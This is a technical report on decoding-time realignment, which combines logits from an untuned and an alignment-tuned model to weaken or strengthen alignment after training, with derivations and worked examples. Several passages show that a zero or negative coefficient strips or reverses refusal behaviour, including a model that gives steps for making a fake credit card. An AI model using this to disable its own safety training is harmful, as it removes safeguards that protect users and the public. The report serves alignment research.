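# Adjusting Alignment Strength at Decoding Time by Scaling the Difference Between Tuned and Untuned Models

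## What is scaled, and what the coefficient does

A large language model first learns language and general knowledge in a long round of training. Later rounds, called alignment training, change how it responds to instructions, what tone it takes and which requests it refuses. Developers normally set the strength of this change during training. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), which Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), adjusts that strength afterwards, while the model generates text.

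The method runs two versions of the same model, one from before alignment training and one from after it. At each step, both versions score the possible next words, and the difference between their scores is the effect of alignment training at that point in the text. Multiplying this difference by a coefficient below one weakens the alignment, while a coefficient above one strengthens it, up to a point where the text starts to lose coherence. Neither adjustment requires new training.

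### From scores to text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. A program then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, in a loop called *decoding*. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

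What follows depends on two properties of softmax. First, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the division. Second, adding a number to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token. Adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles them. Because adding to logits multiplies probabilities, a small change in the logits can greatly change what the model writes.

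### Where the difference comes from

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on a very large body of unlabelled text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a much smaller set of good responses, many of which experts write for the purpose. Preference training, the stage after SFT, uses people's choices between two responses, which are cheaper to collect than these expensive demonstrations.

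There are two common ways to tune a model on preference pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to score the preferred response in each pair higher. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, each relative to its probability under the starting model. It needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains.

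Both need a fixed *reference model* for comparison. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) says that developers use a frozen copy of either the SFT model or the pretrained base model. The scaling method also compares two models. The *untuned model* is the model before the training stage whose effect one wants to scale, and the *tuned model* is the same model after that stage. If the untuned model is an SFT model, the difference contains only preference training, whereas starting from a pretrained base model adds SFT, including whatever taught the model to hold a conversation. Doubling the difference therefore has a different effect in each case, so anyone comparing two published results should check which pair the experimenters used.

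### The penalty and its weight

The penalty in preference training exists because reward models make mistakes. A language model that pursues the reward and nothing else may end up exploiting those mistakes, so developers typically maximize

average reward − β × KL(model in training ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To estimate it, one samples responses from the model in training and computes the *log-ratio* of each, which is the log of its probability under that model minus the log of its probability under the reference. The average of these log-ratios estimates the divergence. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the model in training assigns more probability to text that is unlikely under the reference. Implementations often compute the penalty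 token by token, as β times each token's log-ratio, which is the form *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives. The decoding method later scales the same log-ratio that training penalises.

The weight β is the *regularization strength*. A large β keeps the model so close to the reference that the alignment is weak. A small β allows *reward hacking*, in which the model scores well on the trained reward but fails at what the reward was meant to measure. Liu and colleagues cite two early experiments. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that letting a model move further from its SFT version raised its reward but made its text less natural. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had people judge summaries from models at varying distances from the SFT model. Quality first rose with distance and then fell, although the more distant models still scored well on their trained reward. The best distance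 is therefore somewhere in the middle, and the trained reward can't be used to find it.

The usual way to choose β is to train the model several times with different values and compare the results. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies decoding-time realignment to image-generating diffusion models, describes such a sweep as standard practice and computationally intensive. Liu and colleagues aimed to avoid most of that computation.

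### The scaling rule

At every step of decoding, both models read the same prompt and the same text so far, and each produces its logits. The rule combines them:

new logits = untuned logits + λ × (tuned logits − untuned logits).

Multiplying out the bracket gives an equivalent form, which is the one that Liu and colleagues print:

new logits = λ × tuned logits + (1 − λ) × untuned logits.

Softmax turns the new logits into probabilities, a program draws one token, and both models then continue from the text with that token added. The number λ is the *coefficient*. Using log-probabilities instead of logits gives the same result, because for any one model the two differ only by an amount that is the same for every token, and softmax removes it. The rule can therefore be described as scaling either the difference in logits or the log-ratio.

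Setting λ = 0 gives the untuned model, and λ = 1 gives the tuned model. Values between 0 and 1 give *interpolation*, where each token's new score lies between the scores from the two models. Values below 0 or above 1 give *extrapolation*, where the new score lies outside that range. A coefficient above 1 moves the scores further in the direction that training moved them, while a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, past the untuned model. Any coefficient other than 0 or 1 yields a *realigned model*, a distribution over text that no one has trained and that exists only while the two models run together.

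### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model for help with something dubious, and the reply can start with only three tokens: "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well". The untuned model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Alignment training has halved the probability of "Sure", doubled that of "Sorry" and left that of "Well" unchanged, so the log-ratios are −0.69, +0.69 and 0.

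For λ = 2, adding twice the log-ratios to the logarithms of the untuned probabilities (−0.51, −1.20 and −2.30) gives −1.90, 0.18 and −2.30. Exponentiating these gives 0.15, 1.20 and 0.10, which sum to 1.45. Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.10, 0.83 and 0.07. The table shows the results of the same calculation at other coefficients, and its last column is the KL divergence of each result from the untuned model.

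| λ | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Well" | Odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1 to 8 | 0.13 |
| 0 (untuned) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 1 to 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 (tuned) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2 to 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 8 to 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 512 to 1 | 1.14 |

At λ = 0.5, half of the training change is applied, and the two main candidates are equally likely. The refusal, which the tuned model only favours, becomes the usual opening at λ = 2 and is almost certain at λ = 5. Setting λ = 0 removes the alignment. Setting λ = −1 goes further by applying the training change in reverse to the untuned model, which makes it more compliant than it was before alignment training.

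The effect is steep because each unit increase in λ multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by four, as the odds column shows. Increasing λ by five multiplies them by 1,024, so a coefficient of 5 does not make the model "five times as aligned" in any ordinary sense.

Training did not change the probability of "Well", yet it falls tenfold by λ = 5 because "Sorry" takes nearly all the probability. Both of the original models rate "Sure" above "Well", the untuned one by six to one, but the order reverses beyond a coefficient of about 2.6, and at 5 "Well" is more than five times as likely as "Sure". Extrapolation can therefore rank tokens in an order that neither original model produces. This does no harm here, since "Well" is a sensible word, but it is more concerning in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point.

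### What it does to real text

Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule with Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model whose developers published both the SFT version and the version after DPO with β = 0.1. The prompt asks how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0, the response complies and gives steps. At λ = 1/6, it declines to condone anything criminal but then offers a general overview. At λ = 1, which corresponds to the released model, it strongly advises against the idea and warns of the legal consequences. At λ = 10, the warning is more categorical, but words run together and capital letters appear mid-sentence.

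The three-token example would lead one to expect the change of tone and, at least partly, how early it appears. Once the first few tokens of a reply express disapproval, both models are continuing a disapproving text, so a small shift at the start can carry through the whole response. But the illustration covers only one prompt, with one randomly sampled response printed for each coefficient, so we cannot tell from it how often the model would comply at λ = 1/6, or at what coefficient the language starts to suffer. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about which coefficients were run, since the illustration shows 0, 1/6, 1 and 10, while the accompanying text lists 0, 1/6, 1, 5 and 100. The garbling at 10 is still informative because it occurred even though sampling was limited to the 50 most likely tokens at each step, a common precaution against nonsense.

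### Two uses, and where the idea came from

The coefficient can set the strength of alignment for a particular user or task. A single pair of models can then serve people who want different amounts of alignment, but this requires running two models instead of one. The coefficient can also help developers choose β, the regularization strength, for a training run. They train one model, try a range of coefficients λ on it, and treat each result as an approximation of training at a strength of β/λ. If the model was trained with β = 0.1, for instance, λ = 2 approximates training at 0.05 and λ = 0.5 approximates training at 0.2. They then train again only at the values that look promising, and the final product is a single model.

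These uses have different requirements, and a realigned model could meet either one without meeting the other. Text served to users needs to be good, but it hardly matters whether any training run would have produced the same text. To help someone choose β, the realigned model needs to behave like the *retrained model*, the one that actual training at β/λ would produce.

Treating alignment as a reusable difference slightly predates DeRa. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (October 2023), Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues split a tuned model's output into the base model's log-probabilities and a "behavior delta", the log-ratio between the tuned and base models. Their method, emulated fine-tuning (EFT), computes the delta with a pair of small models and adds it to a large base model to imitate fine-tuning the large one. They left the delta at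 full strength and counted the lack of a scaling constant to tune as an advantage over contrastive decoding, an earlier technique. They also blended two deltas, one from a model tuned for helpfulness and one from a model tuned for harmlessness, and wrote λ for the share given to helpfulness. That λ is a *mixing weight*, written w in this report, and is unrelated to the coefficient.

DeRa followed in February 2024. Liu and colleagues kept both models the same size, let the coefficient vary, and gave a reason to interpret it as a change in β. That interpretation requires the model to have been trained with a KL penalty, which can no longer be assumed. In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert reports that recent recipes for training models to use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty. The scaling rule can still be applied to such a model, since it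 only needs versions from before and after the training. But with β at zero, λ has no regularization strength to divide, so the coefficient needs another interpretation.

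## Why the coefficient acts like a change in regularization strength

If alignment training had found the best possible balance between reward and KL penalty at one β, the best balance at every other β could be calculated from the tuned and untuned models, without the reward model or further training. Liu and colleagues prove this for whole responses in a few lines. The proof is sound, so the doubts about reading λ as a change in β concern the assumption that training found the best balance in the first place.

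### The best distribution at a given β

Take a single prompt, and let r be the reward that a response to it earns. Training at strength β tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the untuned model. If training could reach any distribution over responses whatever, the best one would be

tuned probability = untuned probability × exp(r/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of untuned probability × exp(r/β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Z depends on the prompt but is the same for all responses to it. The formula multiplies each response's untuned probability by a factor that grows with its reward. At β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7. At β = 0.05, the same difference in reward multiplies the ratio by about 7.4.

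The usual derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out, uses calculus. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can bring no gain, so r − β × log-ratio must have the same value for every response. Solving for the tuned probability gives the formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gets there without calculus. For any candidate distribution, the objective equals

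β × log Z − β × KL(candidate ‖ the formula's distribution).

The first term is the same for all candidates. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the candidate is the formula's distribution, so that distribution is the unique maximum. The result is much older than language models. Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists were using it by the mid-2000s. In Dymetman's account, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

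### From one β to another

Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

r/β = log-ratio + log Z.

The log-ratio of a response, which anyone can compute from the two models, is therefore its reward divided by β, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. Now consider the best distribution at strength β/λ. Dividing r by β/λ is the same as multiplying r/β by λ, so the new probability is proportional to

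untuned × exp(λ × r/β) = untuned × (tuned / untuned)^λ × Z^λ.

The factor Z^λ multiplies every response equally and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. What remains is proportional to

untuned^(1−λ) × tuned^λ.

This is a *geometric mixture*, a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities. It no longer contains the reward, and it has the same form as the scaling rule for logits. However, the result holds for whole responses, and a decoder only approximates it by mixing one token at a time.

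For a model trained at β = 0.1, a coefficient λ of 10 corresponds to a regularization strength of 0.01. At λ = 1, the strength is β, as *DeRaDiff* correctly states; one sentence in the original DeRa paper mistakenly gives it as 1. Equal increases in λ lower the strength by very different amounts. In this example, going from λ = 1 to 2 lowers it by 0.05, while going from 9 to 10 lowers it by about 0.001.

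One can also keep β fixed and treat λ as multiplying the reward, since only the ratio of the reward to β matters. This interpretation makes more sense for negative coefficients, for which β/λ would be a negative penalty. At λ = −1, the formula gives the optimal distribution for the negated reward at the original β.

### What a larger coefficient buys and what it costs

As λ increases, the log-probability of each response changes at the rate (r − average reward)/β. Responses with above-average reward gain probability and the others lose it. Averaging over responses gives two rates of change per unit of λ:

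- average reward: Var(r)/β
- KL divergence from the untuned model: λ × Var(r)/β²

Var(r) is the variance of the reward among the responses that the realigned model produces at that λ. The second rate comes from writing the KL divergence as λ × average reward/β minus the logarithm of the new normalizing sum, then differentiating. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves this rate in an equivalent form, with the inverse of the strength as the variable.

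The average reward never falls as λ increases. It rises as long as the model's responses differ in reward, and levels off when they all earn about the same. The KL divergence barely changes near λ = 0, where its derivative with respect to λ is zero. At any given λ, a small increase in average reward increases the KL divergence by λ/β times as much. With β = 0.1, this factor is 10 at λ = 1 and 100 at λ = 10.

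Near λ = 0 the variance is roughly constant, so the KL divergence is about ½ × λ² × Var(r)/β², an approximation that also appears in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025). The gain in reward is proportional to λ and the divergence to λ², so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. Bai and colleagues reported this relation from real RLHF runs in 2022, as Liu and colleagues note. The agreement is encouraging, but many other paths away from the untuned model could produce the same curve.

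The arithmetic is simplest when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives exact formulas for this case. Each unit of λ then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If ideal training raises the untuned model's accuracy from 10% to 50%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of 9, so β is about 0.46.

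| λ | Strength β/λ | Correct answers | Variance of reward | KL divergence from untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 25% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 90% | 0.09 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 98.8% | 0.01 | 2.21 |

Accuracy climbs fastest around 50%, where the variance is greatest. Raising λ from 2 to 3 adds less than nine percentage points. However large λ becomes, the KL divergence stays below 2.30, the value for a model that gives only correct answers and keeps them in their original proportions. A value of β means little by itself, because reaching 90% takes a β of 0.23 from this starting point but 0.45 from an untuned model that is already right half the time.

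No other distribution achieves the same average reward as the formula's distribution with a smaller KL divergence. If one did, it would score higher on the training objective, which the formula's distribution already maximizes. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) accordingly treats this family of distributions as the target of many reinforcement learning methods.

These results concern the reward used in training, which may be a poor guide to what people want. As λ increases, the average of any other property of the responses, such as their quality as judged by humans, changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Quality improves as long as higher-reward responses tend to be better. Once λ has shifted the model towards responses where that tendency reverses, quality declines while the reward keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues saw this pattern in their summaries.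 The coefficient can therefore be too large even when the formula holds exactly.

### How near the optimum a trained model comes

The derivation uses the real tuned model in place of the ideal one. Real training can miss the ideal distribution because the network cannot represent it (Dymetman calls this the misspecification gap) or because the search does not find it in a limited number of steps (the optimization gap).

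He illustrates the first with a model small enough to compute exactly. It writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A response is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible responses. The trained model's last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot learn the rule properly. With a weak penalty, the ideal distribution would spread over all nine correct responses. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three responses that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. A network that could represent the ideal distribution also collapsed when β was small, because of the path gradient ascent took. The example is tiny, but it shows that retraining at a low β can produce a distribution quite unlike the formula's.

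Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* where the search is the obstacle. The untuned model gives a best possible response at least one time in six, but plain policy-gradient training, a basic form of reinforcement learning, can still need exponentially many steps to approach the best reward, with or without a KL penalty to the untuned model. Early in training, the average reward rises while the probability of the best response falls almost to zero, and progress then stalls.

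If developers stop such a run during the stall, the best response has a strongly negative log-ratio. Extrapolating with a coefficient above 1 then makes that response even rarer, whereas the true optimum at a lower β would make it more common. Huang and colleagues chose their example to be difficult, so we cannot infer from it how often real runs end up this way.

Errors also grow with the coefficient. Suppose the tuned model's log-probability for a response is off by e from the ideal. Raising the tuned probability to the power λ multiplies this error by λ, before the final rescaling. The error is halved at λ = 0.5 and ten times as large at λ = 10. This alone makes interpolation safer than extrapolation, apart from any problems with individual tokens.

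A good score on the training objective is only limited evidence that a model is close to the ideal distribution. The score falls short of the maximum by β times the model's KL divergence from that distribution, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also derives. A shortfall of 0.01 therefore means a divergence of 0.1 when β is 0.1, but a divergence of 1 when β is 0.01. In practice, developers cannot measure the shortfall, because the maximum depends on Z, a sum over all possible responses.

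DPO's loss depends on β times the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so halving β doubles the gap needed to reach the same loss, as the scaling formula predicts. But for any single pair, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. How far the model moves therefore depends partly on when training stops, and two runs with different values of β match the formula only if they stop at comparable points.

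### Every tuned model is optimal for some reward

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the derivation also works backwards. For any tuned model, however it was trained, one can define the reward of a response as β times its log-ratio. The tuned model is then exactly the best distribution for this *implicit reward* at regularization strength β, so the geometric mixture is exactly the best distribution for the same reward at strength β/λ.

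This gives the formula a definite meaning for any pair of models, but it is true by construction, even for a badly trained model, so it gives no evidence about what retraining would do. Retraining at β/λ would use the original reward model or preference data, and the result would depend on that run's own limitations. The realigned and retrained models could still agree closely if the original and new runs fell short of the optimum in similar ways. Only a comparison with models trained at other strengths can show whether they agree.

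### Training without a penalty

SFT normally has no KL penalty, and some reinforcement learning recipes drop it too, including ones for tasks other than tool use. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits both the penalty and the reference model when training for science and mathematics reasoning, because the reference model and the model being trained did not fit together in the memory of the two available H100 GPUs. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets β to zero, citing earlier work that suggested better performance without the penalty. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty may be unnecessary in reasoning training and may hold back useful updates.

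With β = 0, there may be no single best distribution. Dymetman observes that if several answers are correct, a model that always gives the same one gets the same reward as a model that varies between them. Which of these training produces depends on the algorithm, the learning rate and the number of steps.

The implicit reward can still be defined, though, by setting β to 1 by convention, which makes it equal to the log-ratio. As λ rises, the average log-ratio grows at a rate equal to its variance, and the KL divergence grows at λ times that variance. The coefficient still sets how much of the observed change to apply, and the result still has the lowest possible KL divergence for its average log-ratio. However, the coefficient can't be used to predict the result of another training run.

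λ = 1 also has a different meaning for SFT, because SFT tries to match the frequencies in a set of demonstrations, whereas preference training has no such frequencies to match. Suppose the untuned model answers with a list 20% of the time and the demonstrations do so 40% of the time. If SFT matches that 40% rate and changes nothing else, λ = 2 gives lists 64% of the time, well above the rate in the demonstrations.

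Some recipes keep a penalty but measure it from a different model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that in variants of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the penalty may refer to the current model instead of the SFT checkpoint. β then limits how far the model moves in each stage of training, but not the total distance from the starting model. Huang and colleagues show that after t rounds, each solved exactly with the latest model as its reference, the result is the untuned probability times exp(t × r/β), rescaled. The number of rounds therefore acts just like λ, and ten rounds at β = 0.1 equal one run at β = 0.01 with a fixed reference.

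A larger λ does not necessarily lead to the same responses as longer training, even though both can move the same measurements in the same direction. Reward and KL divergence from the reference both rise with λ, and both rose over the course of the reinforcement learning stage of *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model.

### The choice of untuned model

The derivation requires the untuned model to be the model that the training penalty measured distance from. If developers penalized distance from an SFT model, β/λ describes only the mixture of that SFT model with the tuned model. Liu and colleagues remark that a pretrained model can serve as the reference instead, but the coefficient then also scales the change made by SFT.

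If the reference is the pretrained model, a coefficient of 0.5 may weaken the model's ability to follow instructions as well as the effect of preference tuning. Using the pretrained model as the reference gives the same result as using the SFT model at λ = 1. At other values of λ, it multiplies each probability by an extra factor of (SFT probability / pretrained probability)^(λ−1) before rescaling.

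If the mixture uses the pretrained model as its untuned model, a coefficient of 2 does not match preference training from the SFT model at any β, unless SFT barely changed the pretrained model.

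## Decoding with a chosen coefficient: procedure, error and cost

Once two suitable models are running, decoding with a coefficient takes about ten lines of code. This code only approximates the mixture of whole responses that the theory describes. The approximation is exact at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and tends to be close in between, but it can be very inaccurate above 1.

### Preparing the two models

The two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) should differ only by the training stage whose effect one wants to scale. If the untuned checkpoint comes from a different run than the one that led to the tuned model, the coefficient also scales the differences between the two runs.

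Both models need the same vocabulary in the same order, because the rule combines their logits position by position. Equal vocabulary sizes don't guarantee this, so it helps to compare the tokenizer files. Developers sometimes add tokens during tuning, such as a marker for the start of a user's turn. If the untuned model never trained on such a token, its logit for that token means little, and a large coefficient magnifies the error.

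The tuned and untuned models must also receive the same formatted prompt, since a change of prompt can shift a model's behaviour as much as training does. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 66.8% of grade-school mathematics problems with one prompt and 84.8% with another. If the prompts differed, the coefficient would scale the effect of the wording together with the effect of training.

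A pretrained base model is harder to handle because it may never have been trained on the chat template. The difference between the models then includes the effect of the unfamiliar formatting, even when both receive the same text. A plainer prompt for the base model avoids this effect, but the difference then also reflects the change in prompt, so neither option completely isolates the effect of the training stage.

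A quick test catches many of these mistakes. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, λ = 0 should reproduce the untuned model's text and λ = 1 the tuned model's. The text should differ only where tokens are nearly tied, since rounding can then change which one is chosen.

### The loop

```
prompt = the formatted prompt, as tokens
reply  = empty list

repeat:
    u = untuned_model(prompt + reply)    # logits for the next token
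    t = tuned_model(prompt + reply)
    z = u + λ * (t - u)                  # combine
    z = z / temperature
    z = keep_likely_tokens(z)            # top-k, then top-p
    token = draw from softmax(z)
    append token to reply
until token marks the end of the reply, or the reply is too long
```

Both models continue from the sampled token, even if one of them assigned it a very low probability. Otherwise their next logits would be conditioned on different texts, and subtracting them would be meaningless.

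The end-of-reply token is part of the vocabulary, so the coefficient also affects when the text stops. If tuning made replies longer, a coefficient above 1 will probably make them longer still, so a length limit becomes necessary.

For the Zephyr illustration, Liu and colleagues generated up to 256 new tokens with a temperature of 0.7, a top-k of 50 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

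They also stored both models' weights in 4 bits to save memory. Seven billion weights take about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 at 4 bits, so two compressed models need half the space of one uncompressed model. However, compression adds small errors to the logits, and extrapolation can enlarge them. At λ = 10, the rule multiplies the tuned logits by 10 and subtracts 9 times the untuned ones. If the errors in the two models are independent and similar in size, the combined error is about 13 times that of a single model. Any error the two models share keeps its original size, because the multipliers, 10 and −9, add to 1.

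Compression may therefore have contributed to the garbled reply at λ = 10. A coefficient that makes 4-bit models produce garbled text might still be usable at full precision.

### Logits or log-probabilities

The rule gives the same result with logits as with log-probabilities, because for each model the two differ only by a constant that softmax removes. A program can therefore skip normalizing the two models' outputs separately. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence in their paper's only proposition.

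The constants change at each step as the text grows. They don't affect which token the program draws, but they matter when comparing the scores of whole responses, so the corrections described below need log-probabilities.

### Temperature and truncation

Temperature, written T, divides the combined logits before softmax. In terms of the untuned logits and the difference, the result is

(1/T) × untuned logits + (λ/T) × (tuned logits − untuned logits).

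Raising λ gives more weight to the difference alone, whereas lowering the temperature T gives more weight to both parts. T therefore still has an effect where the two models agree and λ has none. Changing λ can also reverse the ranking of the tokens, which T leaves unchanged.

In the earlier example with "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well", λ = 2 at a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.83 and 0.07. The tuned model alone at a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02. Both settings favour the refusal, but lowering the temperature also penalizes "Well" because it was already unlikely.

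Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, state that the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference in their logits divided by the temperature. A fixed change in logits therefore has a larger effect at a lower temperature. At T = 0.7, the rule's effect on the log-odds between two tokens is about 1.4 times its effect at T = 1. A fair comparison between a realigned model and a retrained one should use the same temperature for both.

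Truncation has to come after the logits are combined. Programs usually discard a token by setting its logit to minus infinity. With λ above 1, the rule multiplies the untuned logits by a negative number, so a token discarded only from the untuned model's logits would get a combined logit of plus infinity. If the token were discarded from both models' logits, the sum would be undefined.

Truncation can also exaggerate the coefficient's effect. At λ = 5, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.988, so a top-p of 0.95 removes the other two tokens and the refusal becomes certain.

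### Why mixing token by token is only approximate

The exact mixture weights whole responses and rescales them once, which requires a sum over every possible response. That sum is infeasible, so the decoder applies the same formula to one token at a time and rescales at every step. Liu et al. and Mitchell et al. both state that this is an approximation.

The same gap appears with a single model. One way to make likely responses likelier is to raise the probability of each whole response to a power. Lowering the temperature raises each token's probability to that power instead, but as *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) notes, this produces a different distribution over responses.

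A small example shows how much the two procedures can differ. Suppose a response consists of a first token, A or B, and a continuation, and that the untuned model assigns A and B equal probability. Ideal training multiplies a response's probability by the factor exp(r/β). This factor is 3 for every continuation of A. After B, it is 12 for one continuation in ten and 1 for the rest.

The average factor after B is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.1. An ideally tuned model therefore chooses A with probability 3 / (3 + 2.1) = 0.59. B is riskier than A but leads to a much better result 10% of the time.

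At λ = 3, each response's factor is cubed, so responses that start with A have a factor of 27. After B, the average is 0.1 × 1,728 + 0.9 × 1 = 173.7, and almost all of it comes from the one continuation in ten that is excellent. The exact mixture gives B a probability of 173.7/200.7, or 0.87.

The decoder has only the tuned model's odds for the first token, 3 to 2.1. It cubes them to get 27 to 9.3, so it chooses A with a probability of 0.74. This cubes the average factor, but the exact mixture requires the average of the cubes. The same error has little effect at λ = 0.5, where the exact mixture chooses A with a probability of 0.58 and the decoder with 0.54.

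| λ | A, exact mixture | A, decoder | Excellent response, exact mixture | Excellent response, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The decoder's error is entirely in the first token. Once it has written B, it picks an excellent continuation 99% of the time at λ = 3, just as the exact mixture does, because there are no later choices to account for.

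The example also shows that the decoder's average reward can fall as λ rises, although it never does in the exact mixture. The decoder's average of r/β is 1.23 at λ = 1, rises to 1.51 at λ = 2, and then falls to 1.45 at λ = 3 and 1.30 at λ = 5. As λ grows further, it approaches 1.10, which is lower than the tuned model's average. A fall in reward at high coefficients therefore doesn't prove the theory of the mixture wrong, since the decoder can cause it even when both models are ideal.

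### Interpolation and extrapolation

The size of the error depends on how much the two models disagree about the rest of the response. To get the exact probability of a next token, one would have to multiply the decoder's value by

F = the sum, over all continuations, of untuned^(1−λ) × tuned^λ

and then rescale. The probabilities in this sum are those of the continuation, given the text so far and the candidate token. If the two models agree completely about what follows, F is 1. F is also 1 at λ = 0 and λ = 1, whatever the models do. Between those values it can't exceed 1, and outside them it can't be less than 1 and has no upper limit.

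In the example, the models assign the same probabilities to everything after A, so F is 1 there at every coefficient. After B, F is 0.86 at λ = 0.5 and 18.8 at λ = 3. Because the decoder leaves F out, it gives B slightly too much probability at λ = 0.5 and far too little at λ = 3. Just above λ = 1, the logarithm of F is roughly λ − 1 times the KL divergence between the models over the rest of the response, so a coefficient slightly above 1 usually causes little error.

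Interpolation is therefore safer, but it can still introduce error in long responses. If the models disagree mildly at each of several hundred tokens, F can fall far below 1. This matters only when some candidate tokens lead to more disagreement than others, because rescaling removes any factor common to all of them.

An experiment by Chan and colleagues shows such a failure without extrapolation. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, two openings, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and generated 200 candidate endings to find ones that suit both. They scored each candidate in two ways, by multiplying the whole ending's probabilities under the two openings and by multiplying and rescaling the probabilities token by token. The token-by-token method scored "a great guy" too high, because "a" is a common next word after both openings, and scored "Carl Sagan" too low.

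The whole-ending scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the probabilities that GPT-2 assigned after "My favorite physicist and author is", while the token-by-token scores had a correlation of only 0.090.

The contrast is too large to apply directly to a coefficient of 0.5. Multiplying two full probabilities, instead of their square roots, mixes them equally but also sharpens the result, as a low temperature does, and sharpening adds its own error. The two openings also disagree about most endings, probably more than a tuned and an untuned model disagree about most replies.

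The error also depends on the kind of training. If alignment mainly changed how a reply opens, for instance by turning compliance into refusal, the two models may assign similar probabilities to tokens after the opening. F is then close to 1 for every token, and the decoder is nearly exact. The risk of error is greater when the reward depends on something late in the reply, such as whether a long calculation ends in the right answer.

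Liu and colleagues report that, on one of their measures, the gap between realigned and retrained models widens above λ = 1. They attribute this to the approximation failing under extrapolation, which is plausible, but imperfect training would also widen the gap, and their comparison can't separate the two causes.

### Sampling closer to the exact mixture

The decoder's error can be corrected without listing every possible response. At each step, softmax divides by a sum. When one mixes properly normalized probabilities, that sum is

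Z_t = the sum, over all tokens, of untuned^(1−λ) × tuned^λ.

The decoder differs from the exact mixture only in dividing by these sums. A program can correct for this with *importance weighting*. It generates many responses with the ordinary decoder and weights each one by the product of its Z_t values, so that the weighted collection approximates the exact mixture. To produce a single reply, the program picks one response with probability proportional to its weight.

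In the example at λ = 3, responses that start with B receive 18.8 times the weight of those that start with A. With enough samples, this raises the share of B from 0.26 to the correct 0.87. With only ten samples, about one run in twenty contains no B, so reweighting leaves its share at zero.

Computing Z_t from raw logits gives the wrong value, because raw logits include constants that change from step to step. Top-k and top-p also cause problems, because they can remove tokens that the target allows. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) points out that every such token must keep some chance of being drawn.

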